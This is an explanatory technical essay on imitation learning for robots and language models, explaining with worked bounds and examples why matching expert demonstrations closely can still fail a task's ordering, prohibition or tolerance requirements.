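# Why closely matching expert demonstrations can still fail a task's logical requirements

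## What is being matched, and what does the task require?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from recordings of a person or system that can already do it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and language models (the systems behind chatbots). It is appealing because many skills are easy to show but hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But a machine can reproduce an expert's behavior very closely and still fail at the expert's job, because what training compares is different from what the job requires.

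### Copying an expert

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup of ice, pour all the ice into the sink, and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) uses this task to show how to write down what counts as success. To teach the robot, a person steers the arm through the task, say fifty times, while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the person's command many times a second. The person is the *expert*, though a program or a stronger AI model can also be the expert. Each recorded run is a *demonstration*. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the current observation to the next action and is usually a neural network.

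*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. Each recorded moment becomes a training example that pairs the camera image and joint angles with what the expert did next. An optimizer adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the recorded actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train photo classifiers. After training, the policy controls the robot arm without human intervention. In such a run, called a *rollout*, the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

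The *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the expert's. Write $n$ for the number of demonstrations and $T$ for the number of steps in each (the *horizon*). At step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $x_t^i$ is the observation and $a_t^i$ the expert's action, and $\pi$ is the policy. When actions are numbers, such as joint angles, a common loss is the mean absolute error:

$$L_{\text{abs}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\pi(x_t^i)-a_t^i\right|$$

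Many systems square each difference instead, which makes one large miss costlier than several small ones that add up to the same amount. When the action is a choice from a list, the policy gives a probability to every option. The usual loss is then the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice:

$$L_{\log}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i\mid x_t^i)$$

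A probability of 0.9 on the expert's choice adds about 0.11 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

Both formulas average over steps and use only observations from the expert's run, so neither includes situations that the policy reached through its own actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore distinguish the loss from performance, which they define as the expected total payoff over runs that the policy itself generates.

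*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far corresponds to the camera picture, the next token to the motor command, and an expert-written answer to the demonstration. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this correspondence in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. The loss is the same logarithmic loss described above. The model continues the expert's text during training but has to continue its own text in use.

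*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning amounts to learning an implicit reward for each token as well as copying the expert, though the optimizer does the same thing under either description. *RASFT* (2026) points out that the loss weights every token of the expert's answer equally, although that answer is only one possible route to the solution. A model that would solve the problem by another route can have a high loss on the expert's answer and still be right, so matching the expert closely isn't strictly necessary for success either.

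### Open loop and closed loop

A large network can memorize its training examples, so engineers hold some demonstrations out of training and score the policy on those. *Held-out loss*, or validation loss, is the training loss computed on these held-out demonstrations. *Held-out action error* is the distance between the expert's actions in them and the actions the policy would send to the motors.

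A policy's loss can be quite different from the error in its actions. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared four policies on a low-cost arm that had to pick out a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. For one policy, ACT, the loss is itself an error in the actions. The other three produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages, and their loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration. To compare the policies, Cowling ran each one as it runs on the robot and took the mean absolute difference from the expert's actions over all scored frames, all six joints, and all the steps the robot would carry out before planning again. The results are still only roughly comparable, because the number of steps between plans varies from 24 to 100 and errors grow with distance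 into the future.

Held-out loss and held-out action error are both *open-loop* scores. The policy receives a recorded situation, the evaluator scores its output, and the next recorded situation follows regardless of that output. A *closed-loop* score comes from rollouts, where a bad action affects what happens next. Kripner and Straka (2026) illustrate in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* how much the two kinds of score can differ. They trained policies to move a chess king between named squares, using five training-set sizes from 100 to 10,000 simulated demonstrations. At about 79,000 training updates, the open-loop action error was 22 to 24 mm for all five. They then trained each policy briefly at a falling learning rate, and the resulting policies' success rates in closed-loop trials ranged from 8% to 48%.

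### What counts as doing the task

Three of the researchers behind the ice-cup example watched a robot pour the ice into the sink, hesitate for a few seconds with the cup above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success, because they had not agreed on a list of requirements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing that list beforehand as a set of yes-or-no questions.

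An item on such a list is a *task condition*. Formally, it is a function $c$ that takes a whole run $\tau$, meaning everything that happened from the first step to the last, and returns 1 if the run meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A run with $K$ conditions succeeds when all of them return 1:

$$S(\tau)=c_1(\tau)\times c_2(\tau)\times\cdots\times c_K(\tau)$$

One zero makes the product zero. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts for which $S(\tau)=1$.

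Scoring each run as either a success or a failure is crude, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) criticize it in *SPECOLA* with some justification. A run that barely failed and a run that badly damaged the kitchen both score zero, and someone has to choose the thresholds that separate success from failure. Still, people want yes-or-no answers about many tasks, and the conditions they set take several forms.

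Some conditions concern only the end state. In the chess task, the king must finish upright with the centre of its base anywhere on the target square, and the arm must have returned to its resting pose. The equivalent in text is a mathematics problem where a checker compares only the final number with the known result.

Others concern the order of steps. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, built simulated household tasks for robot arms, and in one family of them the robot must close a jar before lifting it. A photograph taken at the end might show a closed jar in the right place whichever came first. In text, a program must open a file before reading from it, and swapping those two lines breaks the program while leaving every word of it intact. People often leave order unsaid, which makes these conditions easy to overlook. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification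 Patterns for Robotic Missions*, point out that "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean the kitchen first. (Temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, exists partly to settle such questions.)

Some tasks also require that certain things never happen. Peng and colleagues have the robot fetch an object from among crowded tableware and forbid it to drop or topple anything. A single drop or topple at any point in the run violates the condition, and nothing the robot does later can repair it. For text, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the automatically checkable instructions of IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. One of these is to avoid every word on a given list, so even a thousand-word answer fails if it contains one forbidden word.

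Finally, some conditions require exact values, or values within a tight tolerance. Under Kripner and Straka's stricter definition of success, the king's whole base must lie inside the square. On their physical board, the squares are 31 mm wide and the base is 20 mm across, so the king's center must be within 5.5 mm of the middle of the square in each direction. A placement 6 mm off fails, just as one 60 mm off does. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gives the textual example of an answer that must be exactly eight words long, which a simple counter can check. A ninth word makes the answer fail, even if the word is apt.

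Real jobs combine these requirements. The ice cup task has an end state (cup on the table), an order (pick up, then pour), a prohibition (no tipping) and an exact quantity (all the ice), but published success rates often cover only the end state. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note that a robot can reach the correct final state after contaminating the food, letting go too early or doing things in the wrong order. Peng and colleagues measured this in four policies they fine-tuned and found that between 6% and 21% of the rollouts that reached the goal had broken a safety condition on the way. Those rollouts are failures if the safety condition is part of the task.

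A loss averages how far the policy is from the expert at each step, in situations the expert created. Success depends on the whole run that the policy creates, which either meets the task's requirements or fails. Some measures of closeness to an expert do guarantee something about success, but a small average error doesn't by itself.

### Three different failures

A cloned policy may fail simply because it copied the demonstrations badly, and the obvious remedy is more data. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100, and Cowling found that its held-out action error fell as the number of demonstrations grew. Loss on the training demonstrations can be misleading, however. It was lowest for the policies trained on only 12 demonstrations, because so few are easy to memorize.

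A policy can also copy well by the measure in use and still fail. In Cowling's study, the lowest held-out action error came from a version of Diffusion Policy, one of the three policies that work by cleaning up random numbers, yet it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of the rollouts, the arm never left its rest position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the expert moved in every one. The error comparison somewhat favors this policy, since Cowling scored it over 24 steps and ACT over 100, but 3 in 110 is a poor result for any policy whose actions look close to the expert's.

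Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes something similar in a language model. Verma fine-tuned it on thousands of records of experts who searched, judged the results inadequate, and searched again with a better query before answering. The model's output looked just like those records, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is an anecdote, so a held-out score might have shown that the model had simply copied the experts badly.

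The remaining possibility is that the policy faithfully copies an expert who also failed. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), 16 of 80 demonstrations were good, and in the other 64 the gripper opened too early, while the arm was still lifting the object. A policy trained on all 80 reliably opened the gripper during the lift, as most of its examples did, so it imitated its data well but succeeded in only 3.3% of rollouts. Training on the 16 good demonstrations alone raised success to 93.3%. Foster and colleagues' theory does not rule out this failure, because they measure the learner against the expert and explicitly do not assume that the expert is any good.

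This last kind of failure is the easiest to rule out, by running the checker for the task conditions on the demonstrations before training. The scripted expert in the chess study succeeded in only 93% of its episodes, and Kripner and Straka trained only on those successes. Peng and colleagues likewise discarded every demonstration that missed the goal or broke a safety condition. Their fine-tuned policies still broke a condition in 21% to 42% of the rollouts in which the robot touched a relevant object. Bad demonstrations can't explain these violations, since the training data contained none.

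## Which kinds of closeness to the expert guarantee success?

Screening the demonstrations rules out a bad expert, but how closely a policy must copy a good one depends on how one measures closeness.

### Comparing whole runs

A robot that repeats the ice-cup task never repeats it exactly. The cup stands a little to the left, the ice shifts, the camera picks up different noise. A policy and its surroundings together therefore give a probability to every possible run. Write $P_E$ for the expert's distribution over runs and $P_\pi$ for the policy's. An *event* is any set of runs, such as all the runs in which the cup stays upright. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

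$$\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_\pi)=\max_{A}\left|P_E(A)-P_\pi(A)\right|$$

The runs that meet every task condition are one of these sets. Its probability under $P_E$ is the expert's success rate $p_E$, and its probability under $P_\pi$ is the policy's success rate $p_\pi$. No event has a larger difference than the maximum, so

$$p_E-p_\pi\le \mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_\pi).$$

The proof doesn't depend on what the task's conditions are, so it covers a required order, a prohibition or a tight tolerance, and the engineer doesn't have to know them. If the expert succeeds in 98% of runs and the distance is 0.03, the policy succeeds in at least 95%.

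Nobody can improve this bound without knowing the task. If a task counts as successes exactly those runs that the expert produces more often than the policy does, the policy's success rate falls below the expert's by the full amount the bound allows. Few real tasks are like that, so the bound is usually pessimistic.

In practice, engineers can't measure the distance because there are far too many possible runs to estimate the probability of each. They can measure what the policy would do at single steps of the recorded runs, so the useful bounds start from those measurements.

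### Agreement at each step

Suppose that the actions come from a list and that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. At each step of an expert run, we compare the expert's action with the one the policy would have taken in that state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the two actions differ at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

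Now give the policy control, in the same starting state and with the same luck (the same slips, the same sensor noise). Until it first disagrees with the expert, it takes the expert's actions and reaches the expert's states. If it never disagrees, its run is the expert's run, and it succeeds whenever the expert does. The chance of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the chances at the separate steps, which is $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T=T\varepsilon$. Therefore

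$$p_E-p_\pi\le\min(1,\,T\varepsilon).$$

Foster and colleagues prove a more general link between disagreement and performance. The policy's expected payoff falls short of the expert's by at most the largest possible payoff times the chance that the two ever choose differently in a run. They also show that this chance is the same whether one compares their choices along the expert's runs or the policy's, so engineers can estimate it from the demonstrations alone.

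The bound is informative only if the expert is deterministic. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. A perfect copy that makes its own random choice will disagree with the expert in half of all runs. For such experts, one has to compare action probabilities instead of sampled actions. The total variation distance between the two action distributions at each step then replaces $\varepsilon_t$, and these distances add up in the same way.

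The factor $T$ makes the requirement severe. To guarantee a loss of no more than five percentage points over 100 steps, the policy may disagree at only one step in 2,000. Over 1,000 steps it may disagree at one in 20,000. (When payoff accumulates at every step instead of depending on one final verdict, the same reasoning gives a bound that grows with the square of the horizon.)

At $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $T=100$, $T\varepsilon$ equals 1 and the bound allows anything. This isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the expert always succeeds and the task has a single *critical step*, a step at which a small change in the action changes whether a task condition is met. It might be the moment when the gripper closes. Suppose also that a wrong action at any other step does no lasting harm. A policy with 99% agreement could then behave in any of these ways:

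| Where the 1% of disagreement falls | Runs with any disagreement | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the critical step, never elsewhere | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly, with a 1% chance at each step, independently | 63% | 1% |
| On every step of one run in 100, never in other runs | 1% | 1% |
| Always on one harmless step, never elsewhere | 100% | 0% |

All four policies average one wrong choice per run, so the reported figure of 99% is the same for each. A plot of $\varepsilon_t$ against $t$, however, would show which policy always fails.

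The 1% in the second row depends heavily on the assumption that other mistakes do no harm. A robot that nudges the cup at step 20 may face a scene at step 21 that no demonstration contains. The 1% figure describes the policy's choices in states the expert visits, so it no longer applies after the first slip. The bound of $T\varepsilon$ still holds because it already counts every run with a slip as a failure.

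### Adding up small differences in text

Language models choose each token at random, and the people or models that they copy don't always write the same answer either, so here the comparison has to be between probabilities. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. At a given point in a text, let $p(a)$ be the probability that the expert writes token $a$ next and $q(a)$ the model's probability for it. Then

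$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

This divergence is the average amount by which the model's logarithmic loss exceeds that of a perfect copy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero for a perfect copy and infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a token that the expert sometimes writes.

Divergences add up over a text. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes out the reason for one side of the comparison: a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The expert's probability for the answer factors in the same way, so the logarithm of the ratio between them is also a sum. Averaging over the expert's answers gives

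$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P_E}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}_t\right],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at token $t$ after a beginning that the expert wrote. This is an exact equality. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then turns the total into a total variation distance, and so into a bound on success:

$$p_E-p_\pi\le\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_\pi)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi)}$$

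If a model diverges from the expert by 0.001 nats per token, the total divergence over a 1,000-token answer is 1 nat. The largest drop in success rate the bound allows is then the square root of one half, or about 0.71. So even though the model is almost indistinguishable from the expert at any single token, the bound guarantees only a 29% success rate when the expert's is 100%.

Most of that drop can happen. Suppose the expert always writes the same 1,000-token program, and any change breaks it. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99.9% diverges from the expert by about 0.001 nats per token. It writes the whole program correctly with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, which is a drop of 63 percentage points. In ordinary texts, some changes are harmless, such as rewording a comment in a program. But a reworded comment and a reversed inequality sign add the same amount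 to the divergence if the probabilities are the same.

To guarantee that the success rate drops by at most five points, the divergence over the whole answer must stay below 0.005 nats. For a 1,000-token answer, that is an average of five millionths of a nat per token. Because the bound on the drop scales with the square root of the divergence, halving the permitted drop requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

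Engineers can't tell from held-out loss alone whether a model meets such a target, because the expected logarithmic loss is the divergence plus the expert's own unpredictability (its *entropy*). A perfect copy of an expert who varies the wording could have a loss of 0.5 nats per token, and so could a poor copy of an expert who always uses the same wording. The loss is still good for comparing two models on the same held-out answers, because the expert's entropy is the same for both and cancels out. If the expert is itself a language model with accessible probabilities, engineers can compute the divergence directly.

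### Distance between actions

For a robot arm, the obvious measure of closeness is the distance between its actions and the expert's. For example, an arm might have to push a peg into a hole in 100 steps. The last step is the insertion, which succeeds if the peg is within 1 mm of the expert's position. In this example, each action sets a position directly, so an error at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

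Policy A matches the expert perfectly for 99 steps and is 2 mm off at the insertion. Policy B is 0.5 mm off at every step, including the insertion. Their root-mean-square errors are

$$\text{A: }\sqrt{\frac{99\times 0^2+2^2}{100}}=0.2\text{ mm},\qquad \text{B: }\sqrt{\frac{100\times 0.5^2}{100}}=0.5\text{ mm}.$$

Policy A has less than half of policy B's error, but A always fails and B always succeeds, so an engineer who keeps the policy with the lower error keeps the wrong one. A's advantage is even larger in mean absolute error, which is 0.02 mm for A and 0.5 mm for B.

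Requiring a smaller average error doesn't guarantee success either. If the approach took 9,999 steps instead of 99, A's root-mean-square error would shrink to 0.02 mm and the peg would still miss the hole. A limit on the error at the insertion step would guarantee success, but setting it requires knowing which step matters and how much error is tolerable there, and the loss doesn't include that information.

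*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a condition under which a policy's distance from the expert limits how much worse it can perform. Suppose that changing an action by a distance $d$ changes the expected cost of the rest of the run by at most $L\times d$, for some fixed number $L$. Then the policy's extra cost is at most $L$ times its action error, summed over the steps of the expert's runs. No such $L$ exists for a strict tolerance. The peg goes in at 0.999 mm but not at 1.001 mm, so a change of 0.002 mm makes the task fail, and an even smaller change across the limit would do the same. If the arm had a random tremor, the chance of success would fall gradually as the aim got worse, so an $L$ could exist, but a steadier arm would make that fall steeper and $L$ larger.

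The agreement bound holds even where there are sharp edges, but it counts only exact agreement, and two numbers with many decimal places almost never agree exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give a small example in which a learner has to recover a curve with limited slope from $n$ exact samples. The learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, but its expected rate of disagreement with the true curve is 100%, however large $n$ becomes. Policy B also disagrees with the expert at every step, and the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's is 1, the maximum.

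Rounding all actions to a grid would make exact agreement possible, but it would also send rounding errors to the motors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run in some systems.

### Success without closeness

Policy B never fails even though it never matches the expert, and a language model can likewise reach a correct answer by a different route from the expert's. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions, counting differences in wording. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study what a learner can achieve in this situation. They treat a whole answer as one action. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question, without being told which other answers are also correct, and must then give any correct answer to a new question.

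A learner can answer every question correctly without closely matching the expert. Suppose every question has two possible answers and both are correct, so any learner succeeds without training. Suppose also that there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, and that the expert picked one answer to each question by a coin flip and always gives that answer. At least half of the questions never appear in the training data, and the learner can only guess which answers the expert picked for those. Its average total variation distance from the expert is therefore at least 1/4, and the same construction works for any number of demonstrations.

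A learner can sometimes succeed even when it can't imitate the expert, but the standard training method, *maximum likelihood*, aims at imitation. It chooses, from some class of policies, the one that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability, which is the same as minimizing the logarithmic loss. Joshi and colleagues ask whether this method works when the learner knows little about the expert but has a short list of possible rules for what counts as a correct answer, and one of those rules is true.

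Their construction needs only two rules. In the version with $s=10$, there is one question with 20 possible answers: $y^*$, nine answers $a_1,\dots,a_9$ and ten answers $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$. Rule 1 accepts $y^*$ and the nine $a$'s. Rule 2, the true rule, accepts $y^*$ and the ten $b$'s. The expert always writes $y^*$, which is correct. The learner considers one policy for each rule, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that rule accepts.

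The policy for rule 1 spreads its probability over 10 answers and gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/10, while the policy for rule 2 spreads it over 11 and gives $y^*$ 1/11. After $m$ demonstrations the likelihoods are $(1/10)^m$ and $(1/11)^m$, so maximum likelihood picks the policy for rule 1. That policy writes $y^*$ 10% of the time and otherwise writes one of the $a$'s, which are all wrong. The learner therefore fails 90% of the time, even though the expert always succeeds and every demonstration was correct. More data strengthens the mistake, since after 100 demonstrations the wrong policy's likelihood is almost 14,000 times that of the right one. The success rate is $1/s$, so it approaches zero as $s$ grows.

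The learner can't simply repeat $y^*$, because neither of its two policies does that. Suppose we widen the class to include every policy that always answers correctly under at least one of the rules. Maximum likelihood can now copy $y^*$ on the training questions, but it can fail on questions it hasn't seen. Joshi and colleagues show this with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two rules. The true rule accepts only 0, so every demonstration is a 0, while the other rule accepts both answers. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others is therefore in the class. It gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, the highest possible, so maximum likelihood can choose it. With 100 demonstrations and 1,000 equally common questions, this policy answers at most 10% of questions correctly.

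This second failure is milder than the first because the policy that always answers 0 has the same perfect likelihood, and a real training run might well produce it. The example shows that likelihood doesn't favor that policy, so success depends on whatever else influences training.

### What would rescue maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood works when the learner has a small class of policies that contains the expert. Joshi and colleagues, building on the analysis by Foster and colleagues, state the guarantee for a class of $|\Pi|$ policies and $m$ demonstrations. If the expert is always correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's success rate is lower than the expert's by at most

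$$\frac{6\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

For 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta=5\%$, about 1,300 demonstrations bring this below five points. If the expert sometimes errs, the general bound takes the square root of the same expression, and the five-point guarantee needs about 25,000 demonstrations. In both cases, the proof shows that the learner does well by showing that its distribution over answers approaches the expert's.

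The class in the $s=10$ example was small but didn't contain the expert. An expert who chose uniformly among the correct answers would have been in it, and would have written one of the $b$'s in 10 of every 11 demonstrations. The policy for rule 1 gives those answers zero probability, so a single such demonstration would have eliminated it. The widened class contained the expert but was infinite. The guarantee requires knowing the expert's habits, including which of several correct answers they prefer. That is a strong assumption to make about the students or annotators who write solutions to mathematics problems, and Joshi and colleagues argue that it is more reasonable to assume something about what makes a solution correct.

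It's unclear how much this applies to real fine-tuning. A large language model isn't restricted to two uniform policies, and its earlier training shapes its answers to questions that the examples don't cover. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models might fall short because they fail to match the expert's distribution, but they don't test this.

### Voting over rules of correctness

Joshi and colleagues also describe a learner that makes no attempt to copy the expert. It keeps a weight for every rule on its list, starting at 1. Faced with a question, it gives the answer with the greatest total weight among the rules that accept it. It then sees the expert's answer and updates the weights:

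- A rule that rejects the expert's answer drops to zero.
- A rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's doubles.
- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

In the $s=10$ example, both rules vote for $y^*$, which beats every other answer two votes to one, so the learner is correct from the start. In the example with two answers, the learner answers 0 every time because both rules accept 0.

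In general, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of rules, even though it never finds out which answers were mistakes. For a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions follow. The proof uses the total weight of the rules, which starts at $|\mathcal R|$. This total can't rise, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, so the update adds no more weight by doubling than it deletes from rules that accepted only the learner's answer. The true rule's weight never drops to zero and doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is at least $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so $2^M\le|\mathcal R|$. Without the doubling, a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal R|$.

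This result bounds failures directly, without bounding the distance from the expert. It also holds however the expert chooses among correct answers, even if the way of choosing changes every day. The computational drawback is that a straightforward implementation stores and updates every rule. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

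*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the method from finite lists to rules with continuously adjustable parameters. The learner's total shortfall stays below a multiple of the number of parameters, however long it runs. The vote can still require a great deal of computation, but a computer can carry it out exactly in some cases with essentially one adjustable parameter. One test used film ratings from ten people. In each of 256 rounds per person, the learner picked a film from a menu of ten and then saw which one the person had rated highest. Dewasurendra scored these choices against a simple model of each person's taste, fitted beforehand. The learner's average total shortfall was 3.53, against 14.82 for the demonstrated choices. Because the fitted model set the standard of correctness, the test provides little evidence about whether people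 would like the recommendations. It does show that a learner can outperform its own demonstrations by using what it knows about the possible standards.

For infinite collections of rules, correct demonstrations may not be enough for any learner. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Most of the rules accept 1 for every question, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question. One exceptional rule always accepts 2 and 3 but never 1. An expert who never writes 1 produces the same kind of demonstrations under the exceptional rule as under an ordinary one. On a new question, the learner can answer 1, which is wrong under the exceptional rule, or guess between 2 and 3, which is wrong half the time under an ordinary rule. However it mixes these choices, it will be wrong on at least a third of new questions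 under one kind of rule or the other.

Now the learner can submit a single answer of 1 to a checker that replies only "correct" or "incorrect". If the reply is "correct", the learner can answer 1 forever, and otherwise it can always answer 2. Hanneke and colleagues show that even where demonstrations suffice, a learner can need many more of them than it would need such replies. With up to two correct answers per question, reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where roughly $1/\varepsilon$ replies would be enough.

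## What goes wrong when steps must happen in a certain order?

Whether steps happened in the right order depends on what the robot did earlier, and a policy that receives only the arm's current position has no record of that. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Logic Imitation*, study the resulting failures with a robot arm that spoons soup from one bowl into another. The arm has to reach the soup, scoop it, and transport it, in that order, before the task is done. The experiments on the real arm used red beads instead of soup.

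A person guided the arm through the task twice, and the arm learned from these recordings a policy that turns its current position into a velocity. The copied motion works when nobody interferes. If someone tips the spoon on the way to the second bowl, the beads fall out and the arm still continues to that bowl. A level spoon is in the same position whether it is full or empty, so the policy produces the same velocity in both cases. That velocity is close to the expert's, so the empty spoon ends up where the expert's full spoon did.

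A camera pointed at the spoon might not fix this, because no demonstration shows the spoon empty halfway to the second bowl. The expert could also demonstrate how to recover from this, but Wang and colleagues instead give the robot an explicit description of the required order.

### Modes, a formula and an automaton

The robot has three yes-or-no sensors. A *mode* is the set of all situations that share the same sensor reading:

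| Mode | Spoon touching the soup | Soup on the spoon | Spoon at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching ($a$) | no | no | no |
| Scooping ($b$) | yes | no | no |
| Transporting ($c$) | no | yes | no |
| Done ($d$) | no | no | yes |

By these definitions, an empty spoon over the second bowl gives the same reading as a completed delivery. Only what happened earlier distinguishes the two, so the requirement has to include it.

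*Linear temporal logic* can express such a requirement. It adds operators for time to the usual "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\lnot$) and "if…then" ($\to$). $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ "eventually", $\mathbf{X}$ "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ "until". The central part of the soup formula is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbf{G}\big[&(a\to \mathbf{X}a\lor\mathbf{X}b)\land(b\to\mathbf{X}a\lor\mathbf{X}b\lor\mathbf{X}c)\\ &\land(c\to\mathbf{X}a\lor\mathbf{X}b\lor\mathbf{X}c\lor\mathbf{X}d)\land(d\to\mathbf{X}d)\big].\end{aligned}$$

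In words, reaching may continue or lead to scooping. Scooping may continue, return to reaching or lead to transporting. Transporting may lead to any step, and "done" is final. A run can therefore enter "done" only from "transporting". Another clause, $\mathbf{GF}d$, requires the run to reach "done".

Software converts the formula into an *automaton*, a diagram with a node for each mode and an arrow for each permitted change. The demonstrations contain only the forward arrows, from reaching to scooping to transporting to done. The formula supplies the backward arrows, which make recovery possible. When the beads fall out, the reading changes from transporting to reaching, and the automaton produces a new plan that starts with returning to the soup.

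An automaton can also serve as memory. In a cooking task, the robot has to add chicken to a pot and then broccoli. An empty spoon looks the same before and after the chicken goes in, but the automaton has a separate node for each situation, so the robot moves the spoon to the chicken at the first node and to the broccoli at the second.

### Why subgoals aren't enough

The automaton only determines which mode comes next, and a learned motion has to move the arm into that mode. Wang and colleagues require two properties of that motion. *Invariance* means that a motion starting in a mode stays in it until it enters the next mode in the plan. *Reachability* means that it eventually enters that next mode.

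A common way to teach long tasks is to divide the demonstrations into subgoals, such as "spoon in the soup" and "level spoon over the second bowl", and learn a motion toward each. But a subgoal is a point and places no limits on the path to it. A spoon that tips midway and levels out before the second bowl still reaches the subgoal. The maximum tilt is part of the boundary of the transporting mode, so the spoon has to stay within it all the way across. When Wang and colleagues learned a separate motion for each segment, some still left their modes.

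Replanning doesn't solve the problem either. If the learned transporting motion always tips the spoon at the same place, the automaton sends the arm back for more soup and the spoon tips again. Each change of mode is legal, but the run never finishes. Wang and colleagues observed such loops in simulation.

### A stable motion for each mode

To get reachability, Wang and colleagues learn each mode's motion as a *dynamical system* in which every path leads to one point, the *attractor* $x^*$. They set the attractor at the average of the places where the demonstrations left the mode, which puts it on the border with the next one. The learning algorithm fits velocities to the demonstrations, but only allows velocities that make the quantity

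$$V(x)=(x-x^*)^{\mathsf T}P\,(x-x^*)$$

fall everywhere except at $x^*$. $V$ is a kind of squared distance to the attractor, and the matrix $P$ sets how much each direction counts. Because $V$ keeps falling, the arm can't get stuck elsewhere or wander off, wherever someone pushes it. An ordinary neural network trained by behavior cloning has no such property.

To get invariance, the robot must find the boundaries of its modes, because it isn't given the tilt at which the beads fall out. When the sensors detect an unplanned exit, the algorithm places a *cut* through the last position before the exit. A cut is a flat barrier, a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The failed position lies beyond it, while the attractor and the place where the arm entered the mode lie on the near side or on the cut itself. From then on, as the arm approaches the cut, the algorithm reduces the part of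 its velocity directed across the cut, reaching zero at the cut itself. It leaves the part along the cut unchanged, so the arm slides along the barrier.

Wang and colleagues prove that such a barrier doesn't trap the arm when its motion is stable, because the velocity the barrier removes points away from the attractor, so $V$ still falls. A cloned network has no such $V$, so motions that used to leave the mode can stop at the cut.

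### Tests with one mode and with people

The simplest tests used a single mode of random convex shape, with one to three human demonstrations. A run succeeded if it reached the attractor without leaving the mode. Wang and colleagues started runs at demonstrated positions, then at positions shifted by random noise with a standard deviation of 5% or 30% of the workspace. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 50 trials with 100 starting points for each shape.

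| Policy | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 88.9 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Behavior cloning with cuts | 91.9 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Stable motion | 100 | 97.0 | 86.9 |
| Stable motion with cuts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

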